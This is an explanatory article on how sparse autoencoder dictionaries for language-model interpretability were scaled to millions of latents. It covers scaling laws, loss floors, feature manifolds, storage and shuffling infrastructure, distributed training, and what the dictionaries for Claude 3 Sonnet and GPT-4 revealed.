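Each latent needs one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every dimension of the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues gave the example of an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as wide, which would have 1,000,000 latents. The encoder and decoder would each have 10,000 × 1,000,000 weights, or 10 billion, so the SAE for this one layer would have about 20 billion parameters. Their own dictionary of 4,096 latents had about 4 million parameters.

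Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so training ten times as many latents for ten times as many steps takes a hundred times as much compute. Learning rare features requires more latents to represent them and more steps to provide enough examples of them. Bricken and colleagues thought an SAE might need a substantial fraction of the text used to train the subject model, and that training the SAE could take more compute than training the model.

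Gao and colleagues calculated that exploiting sparsity, by skipping inactive latents wherever possible, can reduce training compute by up to a factor of six. But the encoder still has to compute a pre-activation for every latent, so the compute needed keeps growing with the dictionary's width.

### Loss as a stand-in for quality

In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used SAEs for a four-layer transformer to study how much extra compute improves a dictionary and how best to allocate that compute. Templeton and colleagues then studied the same questions for Claude 3 Sonnet.

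Anthropic had no direct measure of a dictionary's quality, so Templeton and colleagues based their scaling laws on the training loss. They kept the L1 coefficient λ at 5 in every run, because changing it would have changed the meaning of the loss. At this setting, SAEs with a lower loss tended to have interpretable latents and to do better on L0 and the number of dead latents. The team still had "little confidence" that this measure was optimal.

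Scaling Monosemanticity trained SAEs with different numbers of latents and training steps, holding the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed, to find the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget. That lowest loss fell approximately as a power law as compute increased. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also rose approximately as power laws, with the number of latents rising somewhat faster.

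Since compute is proportional to latents times steps, the exponents of the last two laws must add up to 1, which puts the exponent for latents a little above one half. If it were 0.55, for example, a dictionary trained with 100 times as much compute should have about 13 times as many latents and train for about 8 times as many steps.

Templeton and colleagues used separate runs to study the learning rate and found that the best rate fell as a power law as the compute budget grew. They extended this trend to the larger dictionaries. For the one with 34 million latents, they used the scaling laws to choose the number of training steps and a narrow range of learning rates, then used the rate in that range with the lowest loss. Runs with less compute thus replaced much of the trial and error otherwise needed at full scale.

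The laws describe the training procedure Anthropic used at the time, including its faults. Much of the compute for the largest dictionary went to latents that died, and a procedure that kept more of them alive would probably have had a different best width.

### Two questions from OpenAI

Gao and colleagues looked for the lowest reconstruction error an SAE can reach with a given compute budget, as Anthropic had done with its own loss. They also looked at the error an SAE of a given width reaches at convergence, when further training barely helps. The error followed a power law in both cases, although the smallest SAEs didn't fit the compute law well.

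"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" calls the compute law "arguably unprincipled". A lower loss is always useful in a language model, which people train for its predictions, but they train an SAE for its latents and have little use for its reconstructions. A wider dictionary also makes reconstruction easier. With 32 active latents per token, there are about 2⁵²² ways to choose the active ones from a dictionary of 1 million latents, and about 2⁶⁵⁰ from one of 16 million. The larger choice alone gives the SAE four more bits per active latent to describe the activation, so its error can fall even if its latents become no more meaningful.

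This advantage remains after training to convergence, which separates the effect of width from the effect of stopping early. The result also depends less on training details. Batch size and limits on gradient size substantially affected the error at a fixed budget, but had little effect on the error at convergence.

Training a dictionary to convergence takes a lot of compute, however. The number of tokens needed grew approximately as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. On the GPT-4 trend, 16 times as many latents need about 6 times as many tokens and therefore about 97 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens but did not have enough compute to train it to convergence.

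They also pointed out that this trend can't continue indefinitely. With a fixed number of latents active on each token, the average latent in the wider dictionary is active on only about 38% as many training tokens as in the narrower one. If the data kept growing more slowly than the dictionary, latents would eventually have almost no training data.

### From 1 million to 16 million latents

For the GPT-4 SAEs, Gao and colleagues fitted a single formula that covers both width and sparsity:

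L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

- L is the squared error at convergence, divided by the error from always guessing the average activation.
- n is the number of latents.
- k is the number of latents active on each token.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n, so it is a floor that extra latents can't lower. Gao and colleagues called it the irreducible loss. With k = 32, the formula simplifies to about 1.49n^−0.163 + 0.20. The table gives its values for two widths and two levels of sparsity:

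| Latents | Active per token | Reducible part | Floor | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2²⁴ (about 16 million) | 32 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2²⁰ | 128 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 2²⁴ | 128 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

With 32 active latents, making the dictionary 16 times wider lowers the predicted loss by about a sixth. Lowering the loss from 0.30 to 0.25 would take roughly a billion latents. If the token trend held, it would also take about 900 times as much compute as training a dictionary of 16 million latents to convergence.

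Allowing 128 active latents lowers the loss of the smaller dictionary by more than adding 15 million latents does, and it takes little extra compute because the encoder calculates every pre-activation anyway. But the loss alone isn't enough to choose the number of active latents. Using more makes the description of each activation longer, and on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that it also made latents harder to explain with simple patterns of tokens, although it improved other measures up to a point.

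Width brought benefits beyond reconstruction. Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks, such as recognising a text's language or sentiment, and tested how well the best single latent in a dictionary could solve each one. On GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally did better on this test and had latents that were easier to explain and affected fewer of the model's next-token predictions. Training length also mattered, since latents that could solve the tasks began to develop in the largest GPT-4 dictionary only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through the run.

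Gao and colleagues compared subject models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family and found that, with k held at 32, the larger ones needed more latents to reach the same error. Adding latents also reduced the error more slowly for the larger models. A larger model usually has longer activation vectors, so each additional latent requires more compute.

### Why the loss might stop falling

Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, because an arbitrarily wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly, but both of their scaling laws fitted the data much better with one. They suggested that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, and that the least structured resemble random noise.

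To test how SAEs handle noise, some were trained on random 768-dimensional vectors. Their error fell as n^−0.04, where n is the number of latents, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small's activations, but more than 30 million times as many for the random vectors. At any practical width, noise would look like a floor on the error, even if the error never stopped falling.

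The floor does little harm if it is noise, because noise contains nothing to interpret, but it is more worrying if it contains structure that an SAE can't express. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) investigated one such case, in which a model's activations lie on a curved surface. An SAE has to approximate that surface with combinations of straight directions. A few active latents span only a flat region, and the gap between this region and the surface increases with the curvature.

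Researchers fitted scaling laws to 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs that covers all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. They also estimated how curved the activations are at each layer and how many dimensions they occupy locally. Widening the SAEs reduced error faster in some layers than in others, and curvature alone accounted for 93% of this variation in the larger model. Together, curvature and dimension predicted the rates for layers left out of the fit better than any curve based only on a layer's depth.

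Outside the earliest layers, width helped most about five-sixths of the way through the models, where Gao and colleagues had trained their GPT-4 dictionaries. It helped less in the middle, where Anthropic trained its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. If other language models follow the same pattern, the GPT-4 law is too optimistic for their middle layers. This is tentative because Gao and colleagues fitted the law at only one relative depth.

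Dimension and curvature tend to rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary the two separately. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the SAEs got wider, except on surfaces with very few dimensions. Curvature mainly determined the error that remained at the largest width, and SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

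The evidence for a floor in real models is weaker. Only six of the 68 layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate one. Still, in both models, the layers with more curvature and more dimensions had higher floors. The Gemma Scope SAEs also had different training budgets at different widths, so part of the slowdown could come from training. Zaher and colleagues did not claim that the remaining error would persist in an infinitely wide dictionary.

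### Can one feature absorb millions of latents?

Curvature could also affect how an SAE distributes its latents. Superposition theory usually treats a feature as a single direction, whereas a feature manifold fills a curve or surface in several dimensions. The days of the week, for instance, could lie on a circle. Bricken and colleagues noted in 2023 that some manifolds have no unique description as a finite set of directions, in which case there may be no "correct" number of latents.

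Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treated SAE training as the problem of dividing a fixed number of latents among features:

Loss = Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where the nᵢ add up to the total number of latents

- pᵢ is the share of activations in which feature i occurs.
- nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to feature i.
- Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on feature i when it has nᵢ latents.

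If every feature is a single direction, each needs only one latent. A dictionary then does best by covering the most common features first, and a larger dictionary finds more and rarer features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), the features left out of a dictionary with n latents contribute a loss proportional to n^−α, which reproduces the power law that researchers observe.

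An SAE can keep reducing its loss on a manifold by using more latents to represent it. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into smaller and smaller arcs. If the loss on a manifold falls as nᵢ^−β and β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is less than α, the number grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)), so a shrinking share of the latents represents new features.

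One manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. The same figure follows from comparing how much one more latent would lower the loss on the manifold and on the other features. If the manifold has N latents, another one lowers the loss by βN^−(1+β), in units of the manifold's frequency. Using it for the i-th most common feature instead lowers the loss by i^−(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, these reductions are equal when the manifold has about 97 million latents and the rest of the dictionary covers about 3 million features.

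The exponent of 0.05 is close to what Michaud and colleagues measured for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. High-dimensional spheres could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. Every point on these spheres was equally far from the centre, but real features vary in strength, which would place their points at different distances. When the researchers added this variation, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They considered this probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause the problem in practice.

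Evidence from real dictionaries is also somewhat reassuring. Latents that divide a small manifold finely should have nearly identical directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs. In one of these SAEs, they examined the latents with a near-identical neighbour and found that the neighbour was always dead. SAEs for the vision model Inception v1 had more near-identical latents, although some could be duplicates. The theoretical model also assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces, and neither assumption holds exactly in a language model. Michaud and colleagues left open whether real SAEs waste latents by dividing small manifolds finely, because nobody knows α or β for a language model.

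### The cost of finding everything

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They thought finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had taken. They didn't calculate this from the scaling laws, since they had no estimate of how many features there are and weren't sure that question was well posed. But it fits their finding that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, and the concern that Bricken and colleagues had raised before the scaling work began.

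They concluded that the field needed much more efficient algorithms and suggested two ways to get them. One was a mixture of experts, which would divide the latents into groups and choose a few groups for each activation. If the encoder used one of 64 equal groups, it would do about one sixty-fourth of the work, plus the work of choosing the group. Gao and colleagues also favoured this idea, but both teams only proposed it in these 2024 papers. The other was to learn rare features from less data, possibly with gradient information.

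Some later methods instead spend more compute on each activation. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes ConSDL, which replaces the single-step encoder with a separate search for every activation. The search takes up about 69% of each training step on average, and the method takes more compute to train than both ordinary and matching-pursuit SAEs. But separate training runs produce much more similar dictionaries, and more of each dictionary is in use. With a fixed compute budget, using ConSDL means training a narrower dictionary or using less training data.

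## What infrastructure did dictionaries with millions of latents need?

Researchers could use the scaling laws to choose the number of latents and training steps, but they still had to get billions of activation vectors to the processors. They run the subject model on text, store its activations, shuffle them, train the SAE, and search for texts that activate each latent. One machine can do all of this for a small dictionary, but as dictionaries grew to millions of latents, storage, shuffling, training and search all became too large for a single machine.

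### Storing the activations

Activation vectors take up far more space than the text they come from. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on Google's open Gemma 2 language models. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 billion vectors from one place in one layer filled about 100 TiB (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). Each token's vector took roughly 14 KB, while the token itself fits in 4 bytes. Covering three places in every layer of two models took about 17 PiB, or 17,000 TiB, and the whole project stored about 20 PiB.

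Instead of storing activations, researchers can run the subject model again whenever an SAE needs data. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They also wanted to train several SAEs on the same activations with different sparsity penalties. Generating activations during training makes more sense if disk space is limited, the disks are slow, or researchers already know which settings they want.

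### Why the order matters

The subject model processes one piece of text, or context, at a time, so neighbouring vectors in storage usually come from the same context and resemble each other. *How to shuffle a big dataset*, a post from the trading firm Jane Street, illustrates the problem with a classifier that trains on 50,000 pictures of cats followed by 50,000 of dogs. It first learns to answer "cat" every time, then "dog" every time, and loses most of the finer distinctions. An SAE that trains on one document after another has a milder version of this problem. Similar vectors also waste compute. A batch with 64 copies of every vector takes as long to process as a batch of the same size without duplicates, but contains only as much information as a batch one sixty-fourth the size.

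Bricken and colleagues took 250 vectors from each of 40 million contexts and trained on batches of 8,192. Without shuffling, a batch would cover only about 33 contexts, while a full shuffle would leave on average less than one pair of vectors from the same context in each batch.

A partial shuffle may be enough. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled within groups of about a million vectors and guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but they did not test this systematically. Conmy's quick experiments in 2023 found no clear benefit from shuffling at all. There are good reasons to mix contexts, but there is little evidence that SAEs need a full shuffle of the dataset.

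### Anthropic's distributed shuffle

Anthropic's first training datasets fit on one GPU, which made shuffling trivial. When the data outgrew memory, the team chose a method that was quick to build. The team generated a random order for the whole dataset and divided the output among K jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote out its 1/K share. Shuffling this way took hours at first and days later, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024).

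Adding more jobs could not solve the problem, because each job still had to read the whole dataset. At 1 GB per second, reading 100 TB takes about 28 hours. If each job can hold 100 GB in memory, shuffling 100 TB takes 1,000 jobs, which together read 100 PB.

According to Anthropic's post, the team had 100 billion training data points of 1 KB each, or 100 TB in total, by the time it was working on "Towards Monosemanticity". The paper reports 10 billion vectors. A vector of 512 numbers takes up 1 KB at 2 bytes per number, so the paper's dataset would be about 10 TB. Neither publication explains the difference.

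Anthropic found a better method, a two-pass shuffle, in Jane Street's post. The first pass reads the data in order and appends each item to a randomly chosen pile. The second loads one pile at a time into memory, shuffles it, and adds it to the output. The result is the same as giving every item a random number between 0 and 1 and sorting by that number. With 1,000 piles, the first pass sorts by the first three digits and the second sorts by the rest.

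Both passes read long stretches of data in sequence, which is much faster than fetching scattered items. Jane Street compared the two approaches on 220 million examples of 9 KB each. Fetching them one by one in random order would have taken 2.75 years, compared with about a day for the two-pass shuffle.

Two passes are not enough if the piles themselves are too large for memory, so Anthropic extended the method to any number of passes:

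1. Divide the data among N jobs. Each job reads its share, shuffles it, and writes it out as K files of equal size.
2. Group the first file from every job, then the second file from every job, and so on. The first group contains the data for the first 1/K of the final order, but its contents still need shuffling.
3. If each group fits in memory, shuffle it there and finish. Otherwise, repeat the first two steps on each group.

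With 100 GB of memory per job and 100 output files, one pass can shuffle 100 GB, two can shuffle 10 TB, and three can shuffle 1 PB. A dataset of 100 TB therefore needs three passes:

| Pass | Data at the start | Jobs | Data at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 group of 100 TB | 1,000 | 100 groups of 1 TB |
| 2 | 100 groups of 1 TB | 10 per group | 10,000 groups of 10 GB |
| 3 | 10,000 groups of 10 GB | 1 per group | Finished shuffle |

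The three passes read 300 TB in total, instead of the 100 PB that the first method would need. With 1,000 output files per job instead of 100, two passes would be enough.

Anthropic acknowledged that scalable shuffling was not a new problem and that faster solutions existed. But the new method removed the bottleneck, and the team no longer had to think about shuffling.

### Training across many processors

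A very wide SAE doesn't fit on one GPU. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4's activation vectors, but suppose they had 10,000 entries. An SAE with 16 million latents would have about 336 billion weights. At 4 bytes per number, these weights and the two running averages that Adam keeps for each would take about 4 TB. A typical data-centre GPU in 2024 had 80 GB of memory.

Gao and colleagues combined two standard ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, several copies of the SAE each process part of the batch and share their gradients. In tensor sharding, each GPU holds only some of the latents. They split the largest SAE 512 ways, with 32,768 latents in each part.

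Tensor sharding suits an SAE because each latent's pre-activation depends only on the activation vector and that latent's own weights. Each GPU can process its own latents and produce a partial reconstruction, and the GPUs then add these together. TopK keeps only the k largest latents in the whole dictionary, so the GPUs must share their largest values before computing their partial reconstructions. Gao and colleagues limited how many values each GPU could send to reduce this traffic.

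Some methods for training large language models, such as pipeline parallelism, did not help. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different GPUs, but an SAE has only two layers. With so few layers, there is also little computation to do while data travels between GPUs. Gao and colleagues compensated by using batches of 131,072 tokens, whereas earlier SAE work typically used 2,048 or 4,096. Training on 40 billion tokens takes about 305,000 steps at the larger size and 9.8 million at 4,096, so the GPUs coordinate far less often.

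### What the sparse kernels saved

Ordinary GPU software multiplies by every entry in a matrix, including the zeros. With 32 active latents out of 16 million, almost all the decoder's multiplications would be by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote their own kernels, the low-level programs that run on a GPU, to skip the zeros. One kernel multiplies an ordinary matrix by a sparse one, and the other multiplies two ordinary matrices but computes only the entries of the product that the SAE needs.

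A straightforward training step involves six large multiplications:

| Calculation | Change |
|---|---|
| Pre-activations from the encoder | None, because TopK needs all of them |
| Reconstruction from the decoder | Use only the active latents |
| Gradient for the decoder weights | Use only the active latents |
| Gradient for the latent activations | Compute it only for the active latents |
| Gradient for the encoder weights | Use only the active latents |
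| Gradient for the pre-encoder bias | Add up the batch first, then multiply once |

If the last five take almost no compute, only one of the six remains, which explains the theoretical saving of up to six times. The kernels also saved memory, but the pre-activations still used much of it. With a dictionary of 16 million latents, a batch of 131,072 tokens has 2.2 trillion pre-activations, or 4.3 billion for each of the 512 parts.

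Gao and colleagues reported that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales, and that training at these scales would not have been feasible without their systems work. They did not publish separate measurements for each improvement, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the kernels.

### Keeping the processors supplied

Lieberum and colleagues trained many SAEs of moderate size on Google's TPU chips, which posed a different problem. For the smallest SAEs, moving data onto the chips took longer than the training step, so they used data parallelism, which spreads the incoming data across chips. For wider SAEs, they used tensor sharding to avoid sharing gradients for every weight.

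In one example, eight TPU chips processed a batch for an SAE with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds, using about half of their theoretical computing capacity. At that speed, with batches of 4,096, a run of 8 billion tokens takes about a day. Training also requires fast disks, since a single SAE for the 9-billion-parameter model needed more than 1 GiB of activations per second.

Lieberum and colleagues trained many SAEs on activations from the same layer, so they had the training jobs share several data servers. Each server read a different part of the dataset and kept batches in memory for every job to use. A job that crashed or fell behind could catch up when the servers went through the dataset again. As a result, SAEs with different settings did not necessarily see the same data in the same order, which makes comparisons between them slightly less controlled, but Lieberum and colleagues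 considered the gain in speed well worth it.

*Llama Scope* (2024), which describes SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, also reports that mixing forms of parallelism greatly reduced the memory bottleneck for large dictionaries.

### Finding examples for every latent

To interpret a latent, researchers need to see texts that activate it strongly and texts that activate it weakly. Bricken and colleagues searched 100 million tokens for examples, taking 10 tokens from each context, and displayed each example with the four tokens on either side. Even in a sample this large, a latent active on one token in 10 million has only about ten examples.

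Anthropic also searched 100 million tokens in its later pipeline, but now for millions of latents. With 10 million latents, for example, there are a quadrillion combinations of token and latent. A single job had handled the whole search at first, but the team soon had to divide it into several passes:

1. **Split by data and latents.** Each job takes some of the data and some of the latents. For each latent, it keeps the K tokens with the highest activations and a random sample of other tokens that activate it, ten times as large.
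2. **Split by latents.** Each job combines the candidates for its own latents. No overall top token can be missing, because it must also be among the top K in its own part of the data.
3. **Split by data.** Each job reads its part of the stored activations and copies out the ones around the chosen examples, with a separate file for each group of latents.
4. **Split by latents.** Each job opens the files for its own latents, calculates their activity on the surrounding tokens, and saves the results for the website.

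Anthropic added the third pass later. The original version went straight from choosing the examples to calculating the activity around them. But the examples for any one latent are scattered throughout the dataset, and a job had no easy way to read only the parts it needed. The third pass splits the work by data, so each job can read its part in order and sort the relevant activations into files. A job that works on particular latents can then find everything it needs together. The shuffle uses the same solution, because there too an extra pass over the data is much more efficient than many scattered reads.

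Anthropic already had the subject model's activations in storage, so it did not need to rerun the model for any of these passes.

### Dictionaries for other researchers

People outside the AI companies could train SAEs before 2024, as Nanda's replication showed, and several researchers had shared dictionaries and code for small models. Gao and colleagues released their code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing the latents of their GPT-4 dictionary. Outsiders could look at the GPT-4 latents but could not run new experiments on them, because they had no access to the model's activations.

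Gemma Scope gave researchers a large collection of SAEs for models they could run themselves. The main release had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents, although many of the latents probably overlap. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, there were more than 2,000 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The release announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), compares it instead to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, giving a figure of about 15% of that model's training compute, with some of that training compute excluded.

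Most of this went into covering many layers rather than making any one dictionary as wide as possible. The widest SAEs had about 1 million latents, roughly as many as the smallest of the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. But SAEs for every layer let researchers follow a computation from one layer to the next.

Its successor covers newer models and more of their layers. Storage and parameter totals for the second release come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025):

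| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Summer 2024 | December 2025 |
| Models covered at every layer | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Data stored | About 20 PiB (22.5 PB) | About 110 PB |
| SAE parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion, including related tools |
| Widest SAE | About 1 million latents | About 1 million latents |

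*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also includes transcoders, which use sparse latents to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and tools that cover several layers at once. In the multi-layer tools, a latent in one layer can contribute to the reconstruction of that layer and every later one, which makes 210 pairs of layers in a 20-layer model. Both the parameters and the naive compute therefore grow with the square of the number of layers. The team used a variant of OpenAI's sparse kernels to make the compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but they still had to split the parameters across many chips. They trained transcoders that span all layers only for the two smallest models.

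McDougall and colleagues also saved training time by reusing finished SAEs. They started each multi-layer tool with latents from single-layer SAEs. Simply combining the SAEs repeated the same concept across layers, so they skipped latents that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, they fine-tuned the existing SAEs on conversations instead of training new ones.

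A finished dictionary is far easier to share than the data used to train it. An SAE with 131,072 latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes up just under 4 GB at 4 bytes per number, while its training activations took up 100 TiB. Researchers can download the SAE and use it to examine their own texts without repeating the storage, shuffling or training. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page includes a few lines of code for loading the SAEs with SAELens, an open library that also supports training. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries with about 262,000 latents for most people who want to find or steer particular behaviours. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, builds on the collection.

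Researchers who use these dictionaries are also limited by the choices made in training them. For example, the SAEs with 1 million latents cover only the residual stream. The first collection has them at three layers in each of two models, and the second has them at four layers in each model. Anyone who needs an SAE that wide for another layer still has to collect the activations and train it.

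## What did the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 contain?

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic released in March 2024. They chose the residual stream because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so SAEs take less compute to train. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The residual stream also adds up the output of all earlier layers, which helps if the model spreads one feature over several of them, but not if later layers complete the feature.

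The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They were trained only on text similar to Sonnet's training data, with no images and no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with its users. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the latents did not capture.

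### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

One latent in the largest dictionary was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that the bridge is reliably present when the latent is active, a property they called specificity, and that changing the latent changes Sonnet's behaviour to match.

Bricken and colleagues had measured specificity for Arabic script by checking which tokens belonged to it, but most concepts have no fixed set of tokens to check against. Templeton and colleagues instead gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, about 1,000 examples of the latent's activity and asked it to score how well the label fitted each one:

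| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole text |
| 1 | The label is only vaguely related to the text, or related to a part far from the active token |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to the active token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the active token |

The label fitted the strongest activations very well. Weaker activations also occurred for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere, and the scores fell as activations weakened. To explain this, Templeton and colleagues suggested that Sonnet might use activation strength to represent confidence, or how central an example is to the concept. They also suggested that the SAE might separate features imperfectly, that overlapping features in Sonnet might interfere with one another, or that the label might be slightly wrong.

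It was harder to measure how reliably the latent responds to texts about the bridge, because the researchers had no unbiased way to generate such texts. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in six languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every case, this latent had the highest average activation of any latent in the dictionary.

To test the influence of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the researchers held its activation at ten times the highest value they had recorded. Sonnet then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the latent's direction is connected to the concept inside Sonnet, because the researchers had labeled the latent using only texts that activated it, and the steering prompt was not one of them. But activations ten times the maximum never occur in normal use, so the experiment provides little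 evidence of what the latent does at its ordinary, weaker activations.

### Errors, additions and intermediate steps

Templeton and colleagues also looked for concepts more abstract than the bridge. They used computer code, where they could say exactly what was correct. One latent in the smallest dictionary was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. When the researchers raised it to three times its maximum, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

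Another latent responded to functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. Holding it at five times its maximum activation made Sonnet treat a multiplication as an addition and output 3 as the result of a function returning 1 × 2.

Latents can also represent intermediate steps in Sonnet's reasoning. To complete the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", Sonnet has to get from the player to California and from there to Sacramento. Templeton and colleagues switched off each active latent in turn and measured how much this reduced Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", its most likely wrong answer. Because this requires a separate run for every latent and token, they also used a faster approximation:

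Attribution of latent i = zᵢ(Dᵢ · g)

Here zᵢ is the latent's activation, Dᵢ is its dictionary direction, and g is the gradient, with respect to the residual stream, of the difference between the two answers' scores. The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so ranking latents by activation would have been a poor guide to how Sonnet reached its answer. Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the method found only latents for the input or the output, perhaps because the intermediate steps took place in other layers.

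### Random latents and neurons

All these latents were chosen because they were interesting or easy to label. For a fairer test, Templeton and colleagues took 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and repeated the automated test of 2023, with Claude 3 Opus in place of Claude 2. On average, Opus's predictions were significantly better for the latents than for the neurons. Random latents also scored higher on the scale from 0 to 3 than neurons from the preceding layer.

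The latents weren't simply copies of neurons either. For 82% of a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response from a researcher on an earlier SAE project, objected that 0.3 is very high for a large sample. In a simulation with unrelated random activations, even the best match did not reach 0.02. These observations are compatible, because neurons write to the residual stream and should therefore correlate somewhat with latents, but a neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of a latent's variance.

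### Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They concluded that Sonnet probably has many more features than they had found, which even larger SAEs might extract.

To find out how a concept's frequency in the training text affects its chance of having a latent, they collected between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave Sonnet a prompt naming each concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation specifically picked out the concept. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones did not, with a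 similar threshold in all four categories. For each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below

1 / (number of living latents)

The three dictionaries had about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million living latents. A concept that appears once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably have no latent of its own in the first two but have one in the third. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of living latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

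This relation gives a reason to train larger dictionaries and a way to estimate the compute they need. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living latents. If each concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data for the SAE to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, and the compute in proportion to the square of that number. Going from 11.7 million living latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute. By the same relation, if none of the 34 million latents had died, the dictionary should have included concepts almost three times rarer.

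The measurement has some weaknesses. The researchers estimated frequency by searching for a word in text similar to the SAE's training data, so "lead" the verb counted towards lead the metal. That text also resembled Sonnet's training data, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a concept lacked a latent because the SAE had seen it too rarely or because Sonnet had. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

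Larger dictionaries also divided concepts more finely. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. Other latents seemed to represent new concepts, such as a group about earthquakes that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

### Images and languages

The Golden Gate Bridge latent was active on pictures of the bridge, although its SAE had been trained only on text. A latent for insecure code was active on pictures of people bypassing security measures, and one for software backdoors was active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These latents were active on examples that share an idea but no words.

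The result is encouraging for SAEs because it shows that latents can work on data very different from their training data. But an SAE trained on text can respond correctly to an image only if Sonnet already represents both with a similar direction. The same is true of different languages. The one-layer model of 2023 had mostly shallow knowledge of text, so no SAE could have found such abstract concepts in it. Some of the improvement since then therefore came from studying a more capable model.

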